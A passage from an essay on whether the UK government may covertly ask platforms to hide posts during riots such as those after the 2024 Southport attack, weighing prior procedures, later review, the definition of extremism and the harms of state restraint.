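If a request must wait for a judge's approval during a riot, it may come too late to prevent an attack on a hotel. The best solution is to set the procedure in advance and review the request afterwards. The Siracusa Principles require this even in an emergency that threatens the life of a nation, when a state may suspend some rights. The state must set the procedures beforehand, the legislature must review the measures promptly and periodically, and the government does not have the final say on what was necessary. Since governments must accept review in such an emergency, they have little basis for refusing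 it after a weekend of riots.

Keeping records takes little time, so officials who can arrange a meeting with a company can also write down what they asked for. For example, a representative of X told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the company met Britain's online information team immediately after the Southport attack.

However, later review cannot undo every mistake. If officials wrongly get a post about Saturday's march hidden, restoring it on Monday does not help the organisers. Reviewers may also excuse too much because they know how frightening the weekend was. Short time limits and restricting urgent requests to posts that endanger identifiable people reduce the damage, but some lawful posts will still be hidden when they matter most.

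### Who decides what is extreme?

A government cannot define extremism without relying on its own values. Alexander (2017), a legal philosopher, argues that liberal freedoms depend on a neutrality that is impossible to achieve. Brettschneider would agree that the state is not neutral, since he wants it to openly side with equal citizenship.

The tests reduce this problem by using the word "extremism" as little as possible. Police can look for plans to burn down a building without deciding whether the planners' opinions are extreme. Mistakes about which views deserve criticism are also easier to correct when the state only argues against those views. Officials should have much less discretion over removing posts than over making speeches, because a party that a minister wrongly calls racist can answer, while a person whose post is removed without notice cannot.

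Officials applying these tests still have to judge whether a protest that blocks a road is a crime worth monitoring, and whether "Muslim immigration should stop" denies equal citizenship or only proposes a border policy. Reasonable people will disagree about the second question. The tests cannot make the officials' answer neutral, but they can require officials to publish it and apply it to every party.

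### The harm of doing nothing

Government restraint can also harm people. In 2024, crowds attacked hotels and mosques where people were sheltering, and fear can silence a minority as effectively as a law. The Johannesburg Principles oblige governments to take reasonable measures against private groups that unlawfully interfere with other people's expression. Ober, in *Democratic Rhetoric*, agrees with Brettschneider that a democracy should seek a middle ground between an "Intrusive State" and a "Hateful Society" in which nobody answers hateful speech.

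A government can pass these tests and still prosecute people who incite violence, release facts quickly, condemn hatred in its own name, openly fund campaigns and ask platforms to hide a post that is directing a crowd to its target. There is little evidence that most of the covert methods work, so giving them up may lead to few additional deaths.

This reply is weakest where open methods have already failed. The day after the Southport attack, police announced that the name circulating online was wrong, and the riots spread anyway. A quiet request to suppress the name might have helped, though nobody knows. Such restraint also often protects one group's posts while putting other people at risk. A government that leaves an angry but lawful post online has to protect the hotel some other way, usually with more police officers, and forces have struggled to find enough when riots break out in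 several towns at once.
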